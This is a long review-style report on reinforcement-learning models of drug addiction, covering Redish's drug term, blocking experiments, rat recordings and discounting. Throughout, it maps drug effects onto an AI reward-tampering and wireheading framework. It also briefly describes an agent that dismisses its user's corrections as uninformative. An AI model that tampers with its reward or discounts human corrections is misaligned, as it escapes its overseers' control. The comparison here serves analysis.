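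Redish uses the model to explain features of problem gamblers that earlier models, based on how certain rewards are, did not capture. Problem gamblers have often had a large win in the past, and they explain away losses and believe they can control chance events. The simulated learners were especially susceptible to surprising wins and near-misses. The simulations match known traits of gamblers, but a different model might reproduce the same traits.

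The account also works without a drug, but a drug could act through the background level of dopamine, which the model treats as a long-run average of the prediction error and which controls how stable the categories are. A drug that shifted this level would change how readily the learner redraws its categories. The same chemical could therefore affect both the prediction error and the state representation, and an observer who saw only the learner's choices would have trouble telling which had gone wrong.

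### A meal and a drug with one value

A learner can also make too few distinctions. Suppose it meets a meal with a reward of 1 and a drug with a reward of 0 equally often, and doesn't tell them apart. Both belong to one state, which has one value. With the discount at 0.9, a meal pulls that value towards 0.9 and a drug pulls it towards 0. The two pulls balance at 0.45:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - V) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - V) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = 0.45$$

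The value never settles. At 0.45, each meal gives an error of +0.45 and raises the value by 0.045, and each drug dose gives an error of −0.45 and lowers it by the same amount. If meals and doses arrive in random order, the value typically strays about 0.1 above or below 0.45. A smaller learning rate would reduce these fluctuations, but the average would still be 0.45.

So the learner overvalues the drug by 0.45 and undervalues the meal by 0.45. It takes the drug over an alternative with a reward of 0.3, which has a value of 0.27. If the alternative gives 0.6, with a value of 0.54, the learner chooses it over both the drug and the meal. A thousand more encounters would change neither result, since the prediction errors cancel on average. But each error stays large, and a learner that noticed this could take it as a sign that it had put two things in one category. Dividing the state would then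 let the values move to 0.9 for the meal and 0 for the drug. The same operation misleads the gambler, who divides what is really a single state.

The merged state is a poor explanation of heavy drug use. The drug's value comes from the meal, so it falls as drugs become more common. If nine encounters out of ten are with the drug, the shared value drops to about 0.09 and the learner starts to avoid meals too. This mistake might lead someone to try a drug that resembled something good, but it would not produce the runaway value in Redish's 2004 model.

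### Recordings from rats that had taken cocaine

The best direct evidence about drugs and state representation comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps an animal identify hidden states, which are situations that no single cue reveals. Zong, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states*, recorded from this region in three rats that had previously taken cocaine and three that had worked for sucrose instead.

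The rats smelled one odour per trial and had to decide whether to go to a well for sugar water or hold back. The odours came in two alternating sequences of four. In each sequence, the first and last odours signalled a reward and the middle two did not. Only the middle two were the same in both sequences. Le and Keiflin (2026), in *Cocaine disrupts hidden states in the brain*, compare this to two bus routes that share their middle stops. The first stop has a different name on each route, but a rat should respond the same way at both, so it can treat both as "first stop".

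| Position | First sequence | Second sequence | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odour 5 | Odour 3 | Go |
| 2 | Odour 0 | Odour 0 | Hold back |
| 3 | Odour 1 | Odour 1 | Hold back |
| 4 | Odour 2 | Odour 4 | Go |

Zong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequence a rat was in from the activity of its neurons. In the sucrose rats it did little better than chance, even for most of the trial at the positions where the odours differed. These rats' neurons had come to represent the matching positions in the same way. In the cocaine rats the classifier did significantly better, particularly at the positions with different odours. Their neurons' activity still differed between situations that called for the same response, even though recording began about five weeks after the last cocaine session.

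Whether a rat had taken cocaine accounted for about 12% of the variation in the classifier's accuracy. The difference between the sucrose rats, which had six weeks of training on the task, and rats from an earlier study, which had about three, accounted for a similar 13%. On this measure, the cocaine rats looked much like rats with half the practice. A separate analysis broke the activity into ten recurring patterns. Three of these were the same at all eight positions in the sucrose rats, but none were in the cocaine rats.

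Both groups of rats did the task well. The cocaine rats behaved a little less consistently across the two sequences, but group membership explained 1% or less of the variation on each of the three measures. Le and Keiflin regard the similar behaviour as a strength, because it means a difference in performance can't explain the difference between the neurons. It also means the experiment did not show that the altered coding harmed the rats.

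The comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Zong and colleagues raise. All six rats were male. The control rats spent two extra weeks working for the same reward they earned in the odour task, which may have helped their neurons to generalise. The percentages describe variation among sessions and resampled groups of neurons, so they give little indication of how much the effect would vary between rats.

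*Prior Cocaine Use Alters the Normal Evolution of Information Coding* (Mueller, Sharpe and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, found something similar in another region, the dorsomedial striatum. Rats went left or right for either three drops of vanilla milk or one, and the side with the larger reward switched between blocks of trials without warning. A classifier was used to identify each trial's combination of side and reward size, out of four possible, from the activity of 100 neurons at a time. It was more accurate with neurons from the five cocaine rats than with neurons from the four sucrose rats. The cocaine rats were also slower to switch sides and slower to react. Over the weeks of recording, the sucrose rats' reactions became faster (reaction time had a correlation of −0.45 with session number), while the cocaine rats' did not (−0.03).

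In both experiments, neurons made more distinctions after cocaine. These results count against the idea that cocaine makes a learner merge a meal with a drug, and fit better with a learner that keeps clinic and home apart. Zong and colleagues suggest that someone affected in this way would, when tempted, make less use of what they had learned about drugs at home, in a classroom or in counselling, and that treatments that extinguish drug seeking in a clinic would carry over poorly to life outside it.

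But narrow categories should also limit what the user learned about the drug's attractions, so a drug taken only in one flat would seem attractive mainly in that flat. This fits how particular places and people can set off drug seeking, but it doesn't explain why a drug would attract the user more than food does. Neither experiment offered the rats cocaine during the recordings. The experiments show that a drug can change how the brain divides up a task, but it is still a conjecture that this change leads to compulsive use.

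### When the reward function is fooled, and when the learner is

Input tampering, as Everitt and colleagues define it, also involves an error about the situation, but the error is in the information the reward function receives. To compare the two cases, suppose something can make the drug look like a meal to the reward function, the learner, or both. The true reward from the drug is still 0.

| What mistakes the drug for a meal | Observed reward from the drug | Value of the drug | Value of the meal | Errors after long experience |
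|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | None |
| The reward function | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| The learner | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.45 or −0.45 |
| Both | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |

If the drug corrupts only the reward function, the learner knows it is taking a drug but values it as highly as food because it keeps receiving a reward of 1. Its surprise fades as it learns to expect that reward. If the drug corrupts only the learner's reading of its situation, the learner mistakes the drug for food, receives the correct reward, and is surprised every time. An experimenter who could record a clean prediction error would therefore be able to tell the two cases apart. Teaching the learner to recognise the drug would fix only the second problem.

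When the learner and the reward function receive the same observations, as in the gridworld with the fake diamonds, false observations corrupt both the learner's beliefs and its reward, so the two kinds of failure occur together. The learner then gets no lower-than-expected reward to alert it to the error.

### Beliefs and predictions in the tampering framework

Everitt and colleagues come closest to the state-representation view when they describe what the agent believes. Their agent may not know how the world responds to its actions, which they represent with a hidden parameter. The agent starts with a set of probabilities over this parameter and updates them using the states, actions and rewards it has seen. This is the agent's predictive model. If the agent also can't observe the state of the world directly, it needs a belief state, which is its probability for each state the world could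 be in.

A belief state replaces the single label in the earlier example with a number. Let b be the agent's probability that the thing in front of it is the meal. Its value is

$$V = 0.9 \times \big[\,b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 0\,\big] = 0.9\,b$$

With no clue, b is 0.5 and the value is 0.45, as before. With a smell that is a correct clue four times in five, the agent would value the thing at 0.72 or 0.18, depending on the smell. The learner with the merged state therefore has the correct value for an agent that can't see the difference. Its mistake comes from a lack of information, which Everitt and colleagues' diagrams can show by omitting the arrow from that information to the agent's decision.

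An agent that cannot tell the drug from a meal has a reason to improve its perception. Suppose the two are equally likely, the meal is worth 1 and the drug 0, and the agent can always choose a sure reward of 0.3 instead. Without any clue, it does best to take the unknown item every time, for an average of 0.5. If it could recognise the drug, it would take the meal half the time and the sure reward the other half, for an average of 0.65. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.15 per trip for a reliable test. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that when something affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

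The gambler is harder to place, because the gambler has the information but misinterprets it. In the diagrams, an agent makes the best use of what it knows, so the error has to be in the probabilities it starts with. A gambler who is nearly certain that machines have lucky spells can treat any loss as evidence that the spell has ended. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent that treats its user's corrections as evidence about the reward the user intends. If its assumptions about that evidence are wrong, it may judge a sound correction to be uninformative and ignore it. They blame the designer, who has to supply the assumptions, whereas on the state-representation view the drug supplies them.

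A wrong predictive model can sustain drug use even when the agent reads the present correctly. Redish gives the example of a teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive to girls. He knows he is holding a cigarette but is mistaken about what will follow. The two belief categories of Majha and colleagues cover both this kind of mistake and a misreading of the present. Everitt and colleagues also use beliefs in a remedy that makes the reward depend on what the agent believes about the world.

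### Intoxication and addiction

Intoxication fits input tampering better than addiction does. A drinker who takes a bored listener for an amused one gets a reward from the conversation that a sober person would not. The brain's reward system may be working properly on false information, as it would be in someone pleased by a fake diamond. The tampering is the drinker's own because the drinker chose to drink, whereas a spiked drink would have the same effect without the drinker being responsible for it. Since the drinker's judgement and reward system rely largely on the same senses, alcohol misleads both at once, and it can leave the drinker unable to get home.

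The false information stops when the drug wears off, but addiction persists in sober people, whose senses are more or less accurate. The rats in the orbitofrontal experiment still coded their task differently weeks after their last dose of cocaine. Such a lasting change belongs with the learner's beliefs and categories.

Repeated intoxication could still affect a learner when it is sober. Suppose that an evening in company has a reward of 0.4 sober and 1 drunk, and the learner spends half its evenings each way. If it treats all these evenings as one state, their value settles around 0.63, although a sober evening is worth only 0.36. The learner will keep going out sober and getting less than it predicted. A learner that represents sober and drunk evenings as separate states has accurate values of 0.36 and 0.9, and the difference gives it a reason to drink.

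## The view that drugs act on several parts at once

One drug could cause several of these faults in the same person. Cocaine, for example, might feel good, distort the prediction error and leave a strong habit. Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson took this position in *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), four years after Redish proposed the drug term. They divide decision-making among a planning system that imagines the outcomes of possible actions, a habit system that repeats what has worked before, and a system that recognises the current situation. They list ten ways these systems can go wrong, which they call vulnerabilities, and expect different drugs and different people to involve different ones.

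### Ten vulnerabilities

Redish, Jensen and Johnson wrote the list of vulnerabilities in the first column below. Their names for faults in classifying situations, in discounting and in the learning rate already identify the affected part of the learner. The other entries in the second column, and everything in the third, are this report's own, added for the comparison.

| Vulnerability | Part of the learner | Nearest tampering category |
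|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving away from homeostasis (the body's normal balance) | Reward, through the state of the body | None |
| 2. Changing allostatic set points (the levels the body treats as normal) | Settings of the reward function | Reward function tampering |
| 3. Euphoric, "reward-like" signals | Reward input | Wireheading |
| 4. Overvaluation in the planning system | Values worked out by planning | Interference with beliefs |
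| 5. Incorrect search of situations, actions and outcomes | The planner's search | None |
| 6. Misclassification of situations | State representation | Interference with beliefs |
| 7. Overvaluation in the habit system | Prediction error and stored values | None |
| 8. Wrong balance between planning and habit | Policy | Self-modification of the policy |
| 9. Over-fast discounting | Discount, γ | None |
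| 10. Changed learning rates | Learning rate, α | Interference with the rule for updating beliefs, loosely |

Only changed set points and euphoric signals fit comfortably under reward tampering. They differ from a loss of balance roughly as turning up a thermostat differs from opening a window. In withdrawal the body really is out of balance and the drug relieves it, so the reward function is responding correctly to a changed world. Becker and Murphy's stock of past use is likewise part of the world that the reward function responds to. If the drug has moved the set point, however, the same body now registers a shortage it would not have registered before.

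Several other assignments are debatable. Overvaluation in the planning system counts as a belief problem only if the planner's forecast of the outcome is wrong. If the forecast is right and the drug exaggerates the outcome's appeal at the moment of choice, no category fits. The search problem also fits no category, because the agents in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams compare every possible policy and so can't overlook one.

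Some evidence suggests that a single drug can affect more than one system. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, describes a 2019 experiment in which Groman and colleagues let rats dose themselves with methamphetamine over a long period. The drug disrupted both their planning and their learning from stored values. If it had only shifted control from planning to habit, the learning that supports habits should have survived. The rats whose stored-value learning was weaker before they had any drug later took more of it, so some of the apparent damage may have been there beforehand.

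The faults might also arise at different times. In *Dopamine, Reinforcement Learning, and Addiction*, Dayan (2009) uses a reinforcement-learning account of dopamine to sketch several ways it could contribute to starting drug use and to making it compulsive. He finds its role in starting relatively uncomplicated, but its role in compulsion, vulnerability and relapse much less clear. Which part a drug corrupts may therefore depend on the stage of addiction. For example, someone could start because of a euphoric signal and continue out of habit, and blocking the euphoria once the habit had formed would be too late.

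A list of ten faults can fit almost any observation, so its value depends on whether the faults produce different symptoms. Redish, Jensen and Johnson say that they do. In their reply to commentators, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), they acknowledge that more work is needed to find out whether the list helps to identify and treat different groups of addicted people.

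### Ainslie's objection

One of those commentators, Ainslie (2008), thought most of the list was irrelevant. In *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency*, he argues that whatever a drug does to the brain, it can change a choice only by changing the person's motivation. He also thinks theories of addiction need to explain temporary preference, in which people choose the drug for a while even though they are trying to give it up.

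He thinks most of the vulnerabilities fail that test. Life without the drug may seem grey to an addicted person, but it seems just as grey on days they resist as on days they relapse. Selective attention to the good outcomes is motivated, much like an inflated belief that other people approve of us. Habits give way to planning when motives conflict, so he doubts that they can override a wish to stop, except perhaps where a drug has damaged the brain. He thinks the most likely candidate is overvaluation caused directly by dopamine, in planning or in habit. But researchers had shown that effect only over short periods, and he wasn't sure it would last through a weekend of cocaine use.

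That leaves discounting to do much of the work, and he thinks Redish, Jensen and Johnson chose the wrong feature of it. They mention a high rate of discounting, whereas Ainslie emphasises the shape of the curve. People's valuations of delayed rewards roughly follow a hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kt}$$

Here A is the size of the reward, t is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a drug is worth 1, abstaining brings a benefit worth 3 that arrives five days later than the drug would, and k is 1 per day.

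| Days until the drug is available | Value of the drug | Value of the later benefit | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | Abstaining |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Abstaining |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Drug |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Drug |

The person sincerely plans to abstain, changes their mind about a day and a half beforehand, and would make the same plan again next time. A learner with the usual discount γ never changes its preference like this. If γ is 0.9 per day, the later benefit is always worth about 1.8 times as much as the drug, and if γ is 0.7, the drug is always worth about twice as much as the benefit. Fast discounting with a fixed γ therefore produces a steady preference for the drug, with no conflict.

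Ainslie adds two mechanisms that do not depend on a drug's effects. A person who notices a rising chance of relapse may crave the drug more, which raises the chance again, so a small reminder can set off a sudden craving. Pursuing a drug can also become rewarding in itself, like a game. He compares this to lottery winners who still travel by bus and save grocery coupons.

If Ainslie is right, most rows of the table describe ways of making a near reward look larger or a distant one smaller, not separate kinds of addiction. The main fault would be in how people discount future rewards, which no tampering category covers. He considers this shape of discounting universal, so it is hard to call it corruption. The wireheading row would also be in doubt, because he suggests that opiates may simply be rewards that don't aid survival and otherwise differ from other rewards mainly in power and speed.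 He allows that drugs acting directly on dopamine may be an exception.

However, a common currency doesn't remove the need to know which part is at fault, because faults that look the same at the moment of choice can have different later effects. For example, learning from further doses corrects a single corruption of a stored value, but not a false bonus added on every dose.

In their reply, Redish and colleagues kept their full list of vulnerabilities. They agreed with other commentators that Pavlovian learning, in which a cue triggers a response such as approaching it, also produces actions and that this creates several more vulnerabilities. They also accepted that social conditions matter, and explained that these can change the variables that enter a decision. This is close to Ainslie's idea of a common path, but with many variables instead of one.

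### Addiction without a corrupted part

The addict in Ainslie's account still discounts differently from a standard reinforcement learner. Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, produced addiction-like behaviour in learners with ordinary discounting, accurate rewards and no drug term. They were interested in gambling and video games, where no chemical interferes with dopamine. They also ruled out very steep discounting as an explanation, because it would make the immediate reward the right choice, as in the game of Snake.

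Their simulated world has 22 states. The learner starts in the middle of a row of eight. One end gives a healthy reward of 1 and returns the learner to the start. The other end gives an addictive reward of 10, followed by 14 states of after-effects. Most of these states carry a penalty of 1.2, actions there have unpredictable results, and the only reliable way out carries a penalty of 4. On average, the penalties make the addictive route worse than the healthy one.

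The learner combines two estimates of the value of each action:

$$Q = \beta\,Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

The habit estimate comes from Q-learning, and the planning estimate comes from a model of the world that the learner builds from experience. The weight β runs from 0 (all habit) to 1 (all planning). The learner takes the action with the highest combined value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Only the healthy reward exists for the first 50 steps, and then the addictive one appears.

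Ognibene and colleagues limited how much planning their learners could do. A standard planning algorithm would need about 5,000 updates to work out the right values in this world, and most of the learners could make only 50 per step.

In a simplified calculation, each step in the after-effects gives a reward of −1.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. A planner that counted only three of those losses would value reaching the addictive state at about 7.1, while one that counted them without end would value it at −0.8. The healthy reward, collected roughly every four moves, is worth about 2.9, so a planner would have to count about ten losses for the healthy route to have the higher value.

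The main experiment ran 900 learners at each of six settings of β. Almost every learner came to choose one of the two rewards almost exclusively, and a few early, partly random choices determined which one. The experimenters classed a learner as addicted if it visited the addictive reward more often than the healthy one.

| Planning updates per step | Addicted after 1,000 steps | Addicted after 10,000 steps |
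|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 90% |
| 500 | Up to 20% | 0% |

Among learners that relied mainly on planning, more experience helped the capable planners and harmed the weak ones. Ognibene and colleagues explain that if a learner keeps choosing the addictive reward, it explores little else, so its model of the alternatives stays poor. Among learners that relied mainly on habit, more than a third were still addicted after 10,000 steps, whatever their planning capacity. Learners that mixed planning and habit generally resisted addiction best.

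Learners that used only habit did recover, because Q-learning eventually finds the correct values. They took around 100,000 steps, while the learners that became healthy needed fewer than 300. Over the first few thousand steps, this slow correction would have looked the same as a permanent fault.

In a further test, a longer safe period before the addictive reward appeared, up to 1,000 steps, made addiction less likely at every value of β. In another, the experimenters moved the healthy reward after 2,500 steps, when the learners had settled on it, and a significant share of them became addicted while searching for it. A divorce can also start an addiction in Becker and Murphy's theory, but their consumer is choosing correctly, unlike these learners, who choose badly by their own standard.

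The addicted learners have wrong values, as in the stored-value account, but nothing has interfered with those values, and the reward they observe is the one the experimenters intended. There is therefore no tampering here under the formal accounts.

The result shows that this can happen in a world built to make it happen. Ognibene and colleagues varied the amount of planning but not the complexity of the after-effects, so they infer the effect of a more complex world without testing it. They did not compare any of the learners with human choices. They don't claim to replace the drug-based explanations, and suggest that limited planning could make a distorted prediction error worse, for instance by sustaining a person's plans to get the drug after the habit has faded.

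### Craving, planning and recovery

In a review in *Exploration of Neuroscience*, Manu argues more broadly that models in which a drug hijacks the prediction error misdescribe addiction as compulsion. People plan how to get drugs, and they respond to the size and delay of alternative rewards and the effort they require. Many stop without treatment. Rats that have taken methamphetamine or heroin will choose contact with another rat over more of the drug.

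A rat that prefers company to the drug doesn't refute Redish's 2004 model, because the model's learner also gives up the drug for a large enough alternative. Manu writes that temporal-difference models have no account of relearning or recovery, but the ordinary temporal-difference rule does relearn. In Redish's model, the floor on the prediction error blocks relearning only while the drug is present, so a path that stopped delivering the drug would lose its value. The model does have trouble explaining recovery in someone who simply stays away, because the stored value falls only on visits to the drug path.

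Craving is a stronger objection. Manu cites a 2001 study by Grimm and colleagues in which rats sought the drug more intensely as abstinence went on. A stored value can grow during abstinence only if the model has another process that runs without doses or prediction errors, and Redish's equation has none.

She also reports that mice unable to make dopamine still develop a preference for cocaine. This counts against dopamine as the only carrier of the signal, though another chemical could carry a prediction error in its place. A 2006 finding by Norman and Tsibulsky is also hard to explain with the false-reward account. Rats that received larger doses of cocaine waited longer between them, which kept the amount in their bodies roughly steady. Manu says that standard models instead predict faster responding for a larger reward. The rats' behavior looks more like regulating a bodily state, the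 first row of the table.

Manu's review, which contains no new data, calls the prediction-error models the "most empirically supported" in the field. She nevertheless prefers models in which addiction is a set of beliefs held with too much confidence, such as the belief that using the drug will relieve distress. In these models, craving is a prediction about one's own state, and recovery is a change in those beliefs. She admits that the evidence for them is at an early stage. The formal scheme of Majha and colleagues has a category for such a fault, which would be in the agent's beliefs or in the rule for updating them, but it has no category for the distorted prediction error.

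## Whether learning cancels a drug's effect

The false-reward and false-error views make different predictions once the learner has come to expect the drug. Expectation can cancel a false reward, so a fully expected dose causes no further learning, but Redish's drug term, D, causes further learning at every dose. Experimenters can test for this extra learning in animals, usually with blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in 1969.

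### Blocking in numbers

A rat that already expects a reward after a tone learns little about a light that is added later. To model this, the learner adds up the values of the cues in front of it, compares the total with what arrives, and uses the error to correct both cues:

$$\delta = \gamma R - \big[V(\text{tone}) + V(\text{light})\big] \qquad\qquad V(\text{light}) \leftarrow V(\text{light}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

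With the numbers from the two-path example, long training raises the tone's value to 0.9. The error is then zero when the light is added, so the light's value stays at 0. A control rat that has never heard the tone learns about both cues together, and their values add up to 0.9. The tone has blocked the light if the light ends up with a lower value for the pretrained rat than for the control.

A false bonus of 0.5 changes only the tone's final value, so the light again gains no value. With Redish's drug term, the floor applies once the tone's value passes 0.9, and each pairing then adds αD to the light's value. He therefore predicted that cocaine would not show blocking.

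The table gives the value of the light after 20 pairings with both cues.

| Reward | Light, after training with the tone | Light, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0.44 |
| False bonus of 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Drug term of 0.025, with floor | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Drug term of 0.5, with floor | 1.00 | 1.22 |

His prediction depends heavily on the size of D. If D is 0.025, as in his simulations, the light has a value of 0.05 in one group and 0.46 in the other, which most experimenters would call blocking. After 200 pairings the values would be 0.50 and 0.91. The gap stays at 0.41 because from then on both lights gain the same amount from every pairing. So finding blocking with a drug rules out a large drug term, but it rules out a small one only if the experiment runs for a long time or measures very finely. With a small drug term, unlike a false reward, the light keeps gaining value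 after the tone has come to predict the drug.

### An added cue with cocaine and nicotine

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested the prediction with cocaine. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) describes the design. One group of rats gave themselves cocaine paired with a tone, and another group did so with no cue. Both groups then received cocaine with the tone and a light together. When the experimenters later tested the light alone, it worked as a reward for the rats with no earlier cue, but not for the rats that had already learned about the tone. The tone had blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

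On the figures above, this excludes a drug term comparable to the drug's ordinary reward. It says less about a term of 0.025.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine raises dopamine without making dopamine neurons fire in bursts, and the accumulated dopamine tends to reduce their firing by acting on inhibitory receptors. Nicotine does enhance the bursts, so if they encode the prediction error, nicotine is the better candidate for a drug that adds to it.

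The experiment started with 134 male rats, each of which received either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten days, half the rats in each condition received their reward together with a first cue (a light for some, a pulsing tone for others), while the rest received the cue and the reward at different times. Over the next four days, a second cue always accompanied the reward, with 15 presentations a day. In the final tests, pressing one lever produced only a cue, and pressing the other did nothing. The score is the share of presses on the lever that produced the cue, so 0.5 means no preference.

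| Score for the second cue | First cue came with the reward (blocking expected) | First cue came separately (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The food rats showed blocking and the nicotine rats did not. Jaffe and colleagues present this as a success for Redish, but the nicotine result is hard to interpret. Neither nicotine group scored reliably above 0.5, so even the control rats had not clearly learned about the second cue, which left no clear learning for the first cue to block. The statistical interaction comparing food with nicotine also fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

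The first cue was also weaker with nicotine (0.68) than with food (0.80), and a partly learned cue only partly blocks learning about a second cue, with or without a drug. If the tone had only reached 0.45 when the light appeared, the light would end up at about 0.22, half its value in the control rats, even in a model with no drug term.

Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the quarter of rats that had responded most to the first cue. In the eight food rats, the score fell from 0.92 for the first cue to 0.66 for the second. In the seven nicotine rats it fell from 0.91 to 0.74, which was not a significant drop. They take this to mean that blocking fails in the minority of animals for which nicotine is strongly rewarding, and suggest that in people who respond to nicotine this way, the drug's value may spread to an unusual number of cues. The nonsignificant drop is weak evidence for this, because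 a fall of 0.17 could be real and still miss significance in a group of seven. The experiment also compared two cues in the same rats, with no control group that had learned only the second cue. The idea is attractive because most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it, but the result leaves Redish's prediction for nicotine open.

### A dose smaller than expected

The floor in Redish's model also implies that a learner that expects a large dose and gets a small one should never have a negative prediction error. This can be tested without a second cue. *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) tested it in rats that had learned to press two levers, each of which gave a large dose of cocaine. When the experimenters cut the dose on one lever, the rats came to prefer the other.

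The direction of that change settles little, because Redish's learner would shift the same way. If the cut halves both the drug's reward and its drug term, the value of each lever in his model still rises, by 0.0025 a dose on the full lever and 0.00125 on the other. After ten doses on each, the full lever is ahead by about 0.01. An ordinary learner lowers its value for the cut lever from 0.9 to about 0.61 over the same ten doses, which puts the full lever ahead by 0.29. A shift large enough to see after modest training is therefore evidence for ordinary correction and against a floor with a small drug term. A large drug term could produce a faster shift, but the cocaine blocking result excludes a drug term of that kind.

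### Dopamine at the cue and at the dose

Redish predicted that dopamine would surge at both the cue and the drug, and he cites a 2003 experiment by Phillips and colleagues as support. They trained rats to associate a sound and a light with cocaine and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, with an electrode method fast enough to separate the response to the cue from the response to the cocaine. Dopamine rose sharply at the cue and again at the cocaine.

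This rules out the simplest combination of ideas, that cocaine is only a false reward and that dopamine in the accumbens is always the prediction error. If both were true, the second rise should have faded as the rats learned to expect the drug. But the rise also has an ordinary pharmacological explanation, because cocaine blocks the reuptake of dopamine and so raises its concentration whether or not the learning rule treats the extra as an error. This explanation looks more plausible after the blocking result than it did in 2004, since a predicted dose still raised dopamine in one group of rats, while another group learned nothing measurable about a light added before a predicted dose.

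Expectation changes how much dopamine cocaine releases. *Certain or uncertain cocaine expectations influences accumbens dopamine responses to self-administered cocaine* reports an experiment in which some rats learned one set of cues for cocaine sessions and another for saline-only sessions. For other rats, the cues did not predict whether they would get cocaine or saline. Cocaine raised accumbens dopamine significantly less in the rats that could be certain of it, and presenting the cocaine cues without cocaine lowered dopamine below baseline.

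A false reward explains both findings, and so does the corrected form of Redish's model. A rat that gets cocaine half the time has a value of about 0.45, so each dose brings an ordinary error of about 0.45 plus D, while a rat that is certain of the drug gets only D. The model also explains the dip when cocaine fails to come, because its floor applies only when the drug is present. The findings would contradict only a model in which expectation makes no difference. The experimenters allow for another explanation, that the rats certain of the drug had developed a tolerance tied to the cues.

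### A baseline that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues accepted that the blocking result disproves Redish's prediction and tried to repair the model. They started from Ahmed and Koob's finding that the brain's reward threshold, the level an event has to reach before it activates dopamine cells, rose progressively in rats with long daily access to cocaine but not in rats with short access. So heavy use seems to raise the level against which the brain measures every reward.

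Their learner keeps a running average of its rewards, R̄, and subtracts it from every error. For a dose of the drug,

$$\delta = \max\big\{R + V(s') - V(s) + D,\;\; D\big\} - \bar R$$

This version does not discount future rewards, because subtracting the average reward already penalizes delay. The average also includes the drug term D. If a learner only takes one dose after another and returns to the same state each time, V(s′) equals V(s) and the error is R + D − R̄. The average rises a little with each dose until it equals R + D, at which point it cancels the drug's effect and the error is zero.

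If the average moves at a rate σ, the value of taking the drug levels off at α(R + D)/σ. With R = 1, D = 0.025, α = 0.1 and σ = 0.005, that is 20.5, and the learner needs about 600 doses to get 95% of the way there. Dezfouli and colleagues thus get a slow transition from casual to compulsive use without unlimited growth in the drug's value. In their simulations, a shock before the drug deterred the learner at first but not after prolonged use, while the same shock always deterred a learner working for a natural reward.

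A second quantity, κ, represents lasting damage. Each dose raises it slightly towards a maximum, each natural reward lowers it a little, and the learner subtracts it along with the average. The rearranged equation contains D − κ in place of D, so the baseline reduces the drug term itself. It also affects the learner's other choices. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 after one step and another gives 3 after five steps. With a total baseline of ρ per step, their values are 1 − ρ and 3 − 5ρ, so the learner switches to the smaller, quicker reward when ρ passes 0.5. Dezfouli and colleagues found this growing impatience in their simulations, along with weaker prediction errors for natural rewards. They consider it a weakness of Redish's original model that the pursuit of natural rewards stays healthy.

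They then simulated the Panlilio design. The learner that had already encountered the tone showed no tendency to press a lever that turned on the light, so the repaired model does produce blocking with cocaine.

The repair, however, gives up the claim that learning cannot cancel the drug's effect. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that their drug term is compensable. Insensitivity to punishment now requires a large drug reward, whereas in Redish's model any drug term will produce it, given enough doses. In the false-reward view, a cue that predicts the drug cancels its effect, while in this model much of the cancelling comes from a general baseline that rises wherever the drug is taken and also makes food and money less rewarding.

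The equation still contains the floor, which leads to an odd result that Dezfouli and colleagues point out. If a severe shock follows the drug, the floor hides the shock, just as Redish's floor hid illness in the earlier example, and the error is D − R̄. The learner should therefore press for the drug despite the shock, even after only a few doses. If the shock comes before the drug, it counts in full, and a bad enough shock will stop the learner from pressing. They doubt the first prediction and suggest replacing the maximum with a softer function, or letting punishment affect behaviour by a route other than dopamine. An experiment that changed only the order of shock and drug would help test both models.

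### Producing the dopamine directly

Drugs do many things at once, but experimenters can isolate the effect of dopamine by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. In a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, a dopamine burst at a fully expected reward let rats learn about an added cue. The burst was in effect Redish's drug term, and the result shows he was right that blocking should fail if a drug causes such a burst at each dose. Panlilio and colleagues found that blocking still occurred with cocaine, so the dopamine that cocaine adds can't have the same effect, or has very little of it.

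Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2019), in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, looked at Redish's other claim, that growth has no limit. Their rats held down a lever to earn either electrical stimulation of a fibre bundle that passes by the dopamine system or optical stimulation of the dopamine neurons themselves. In Peter Dayan's simulations, if each stimulation brings an error that no prediction can cancel, the tendency to work grows with every reward until the rat is working as fast as it can, even for weak stimulation. If predictions can cancel the error, the rat settles at a pace that depends on the strength of the stimulation.

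In 26 rats working for electrical stimulation and 9 working for optical stimulation, performance was stable at intermediate strengths. Recordings showed dopamine release with every stimulation, electrical or optical, for as long as the rats worked. This counts against one explanation of the electrical results, that the electrode excites neurons carrying the reward and not the prediction error. If it did, the learner could cancel the reward by predicting it, and dopamine release should shrink as it did so.

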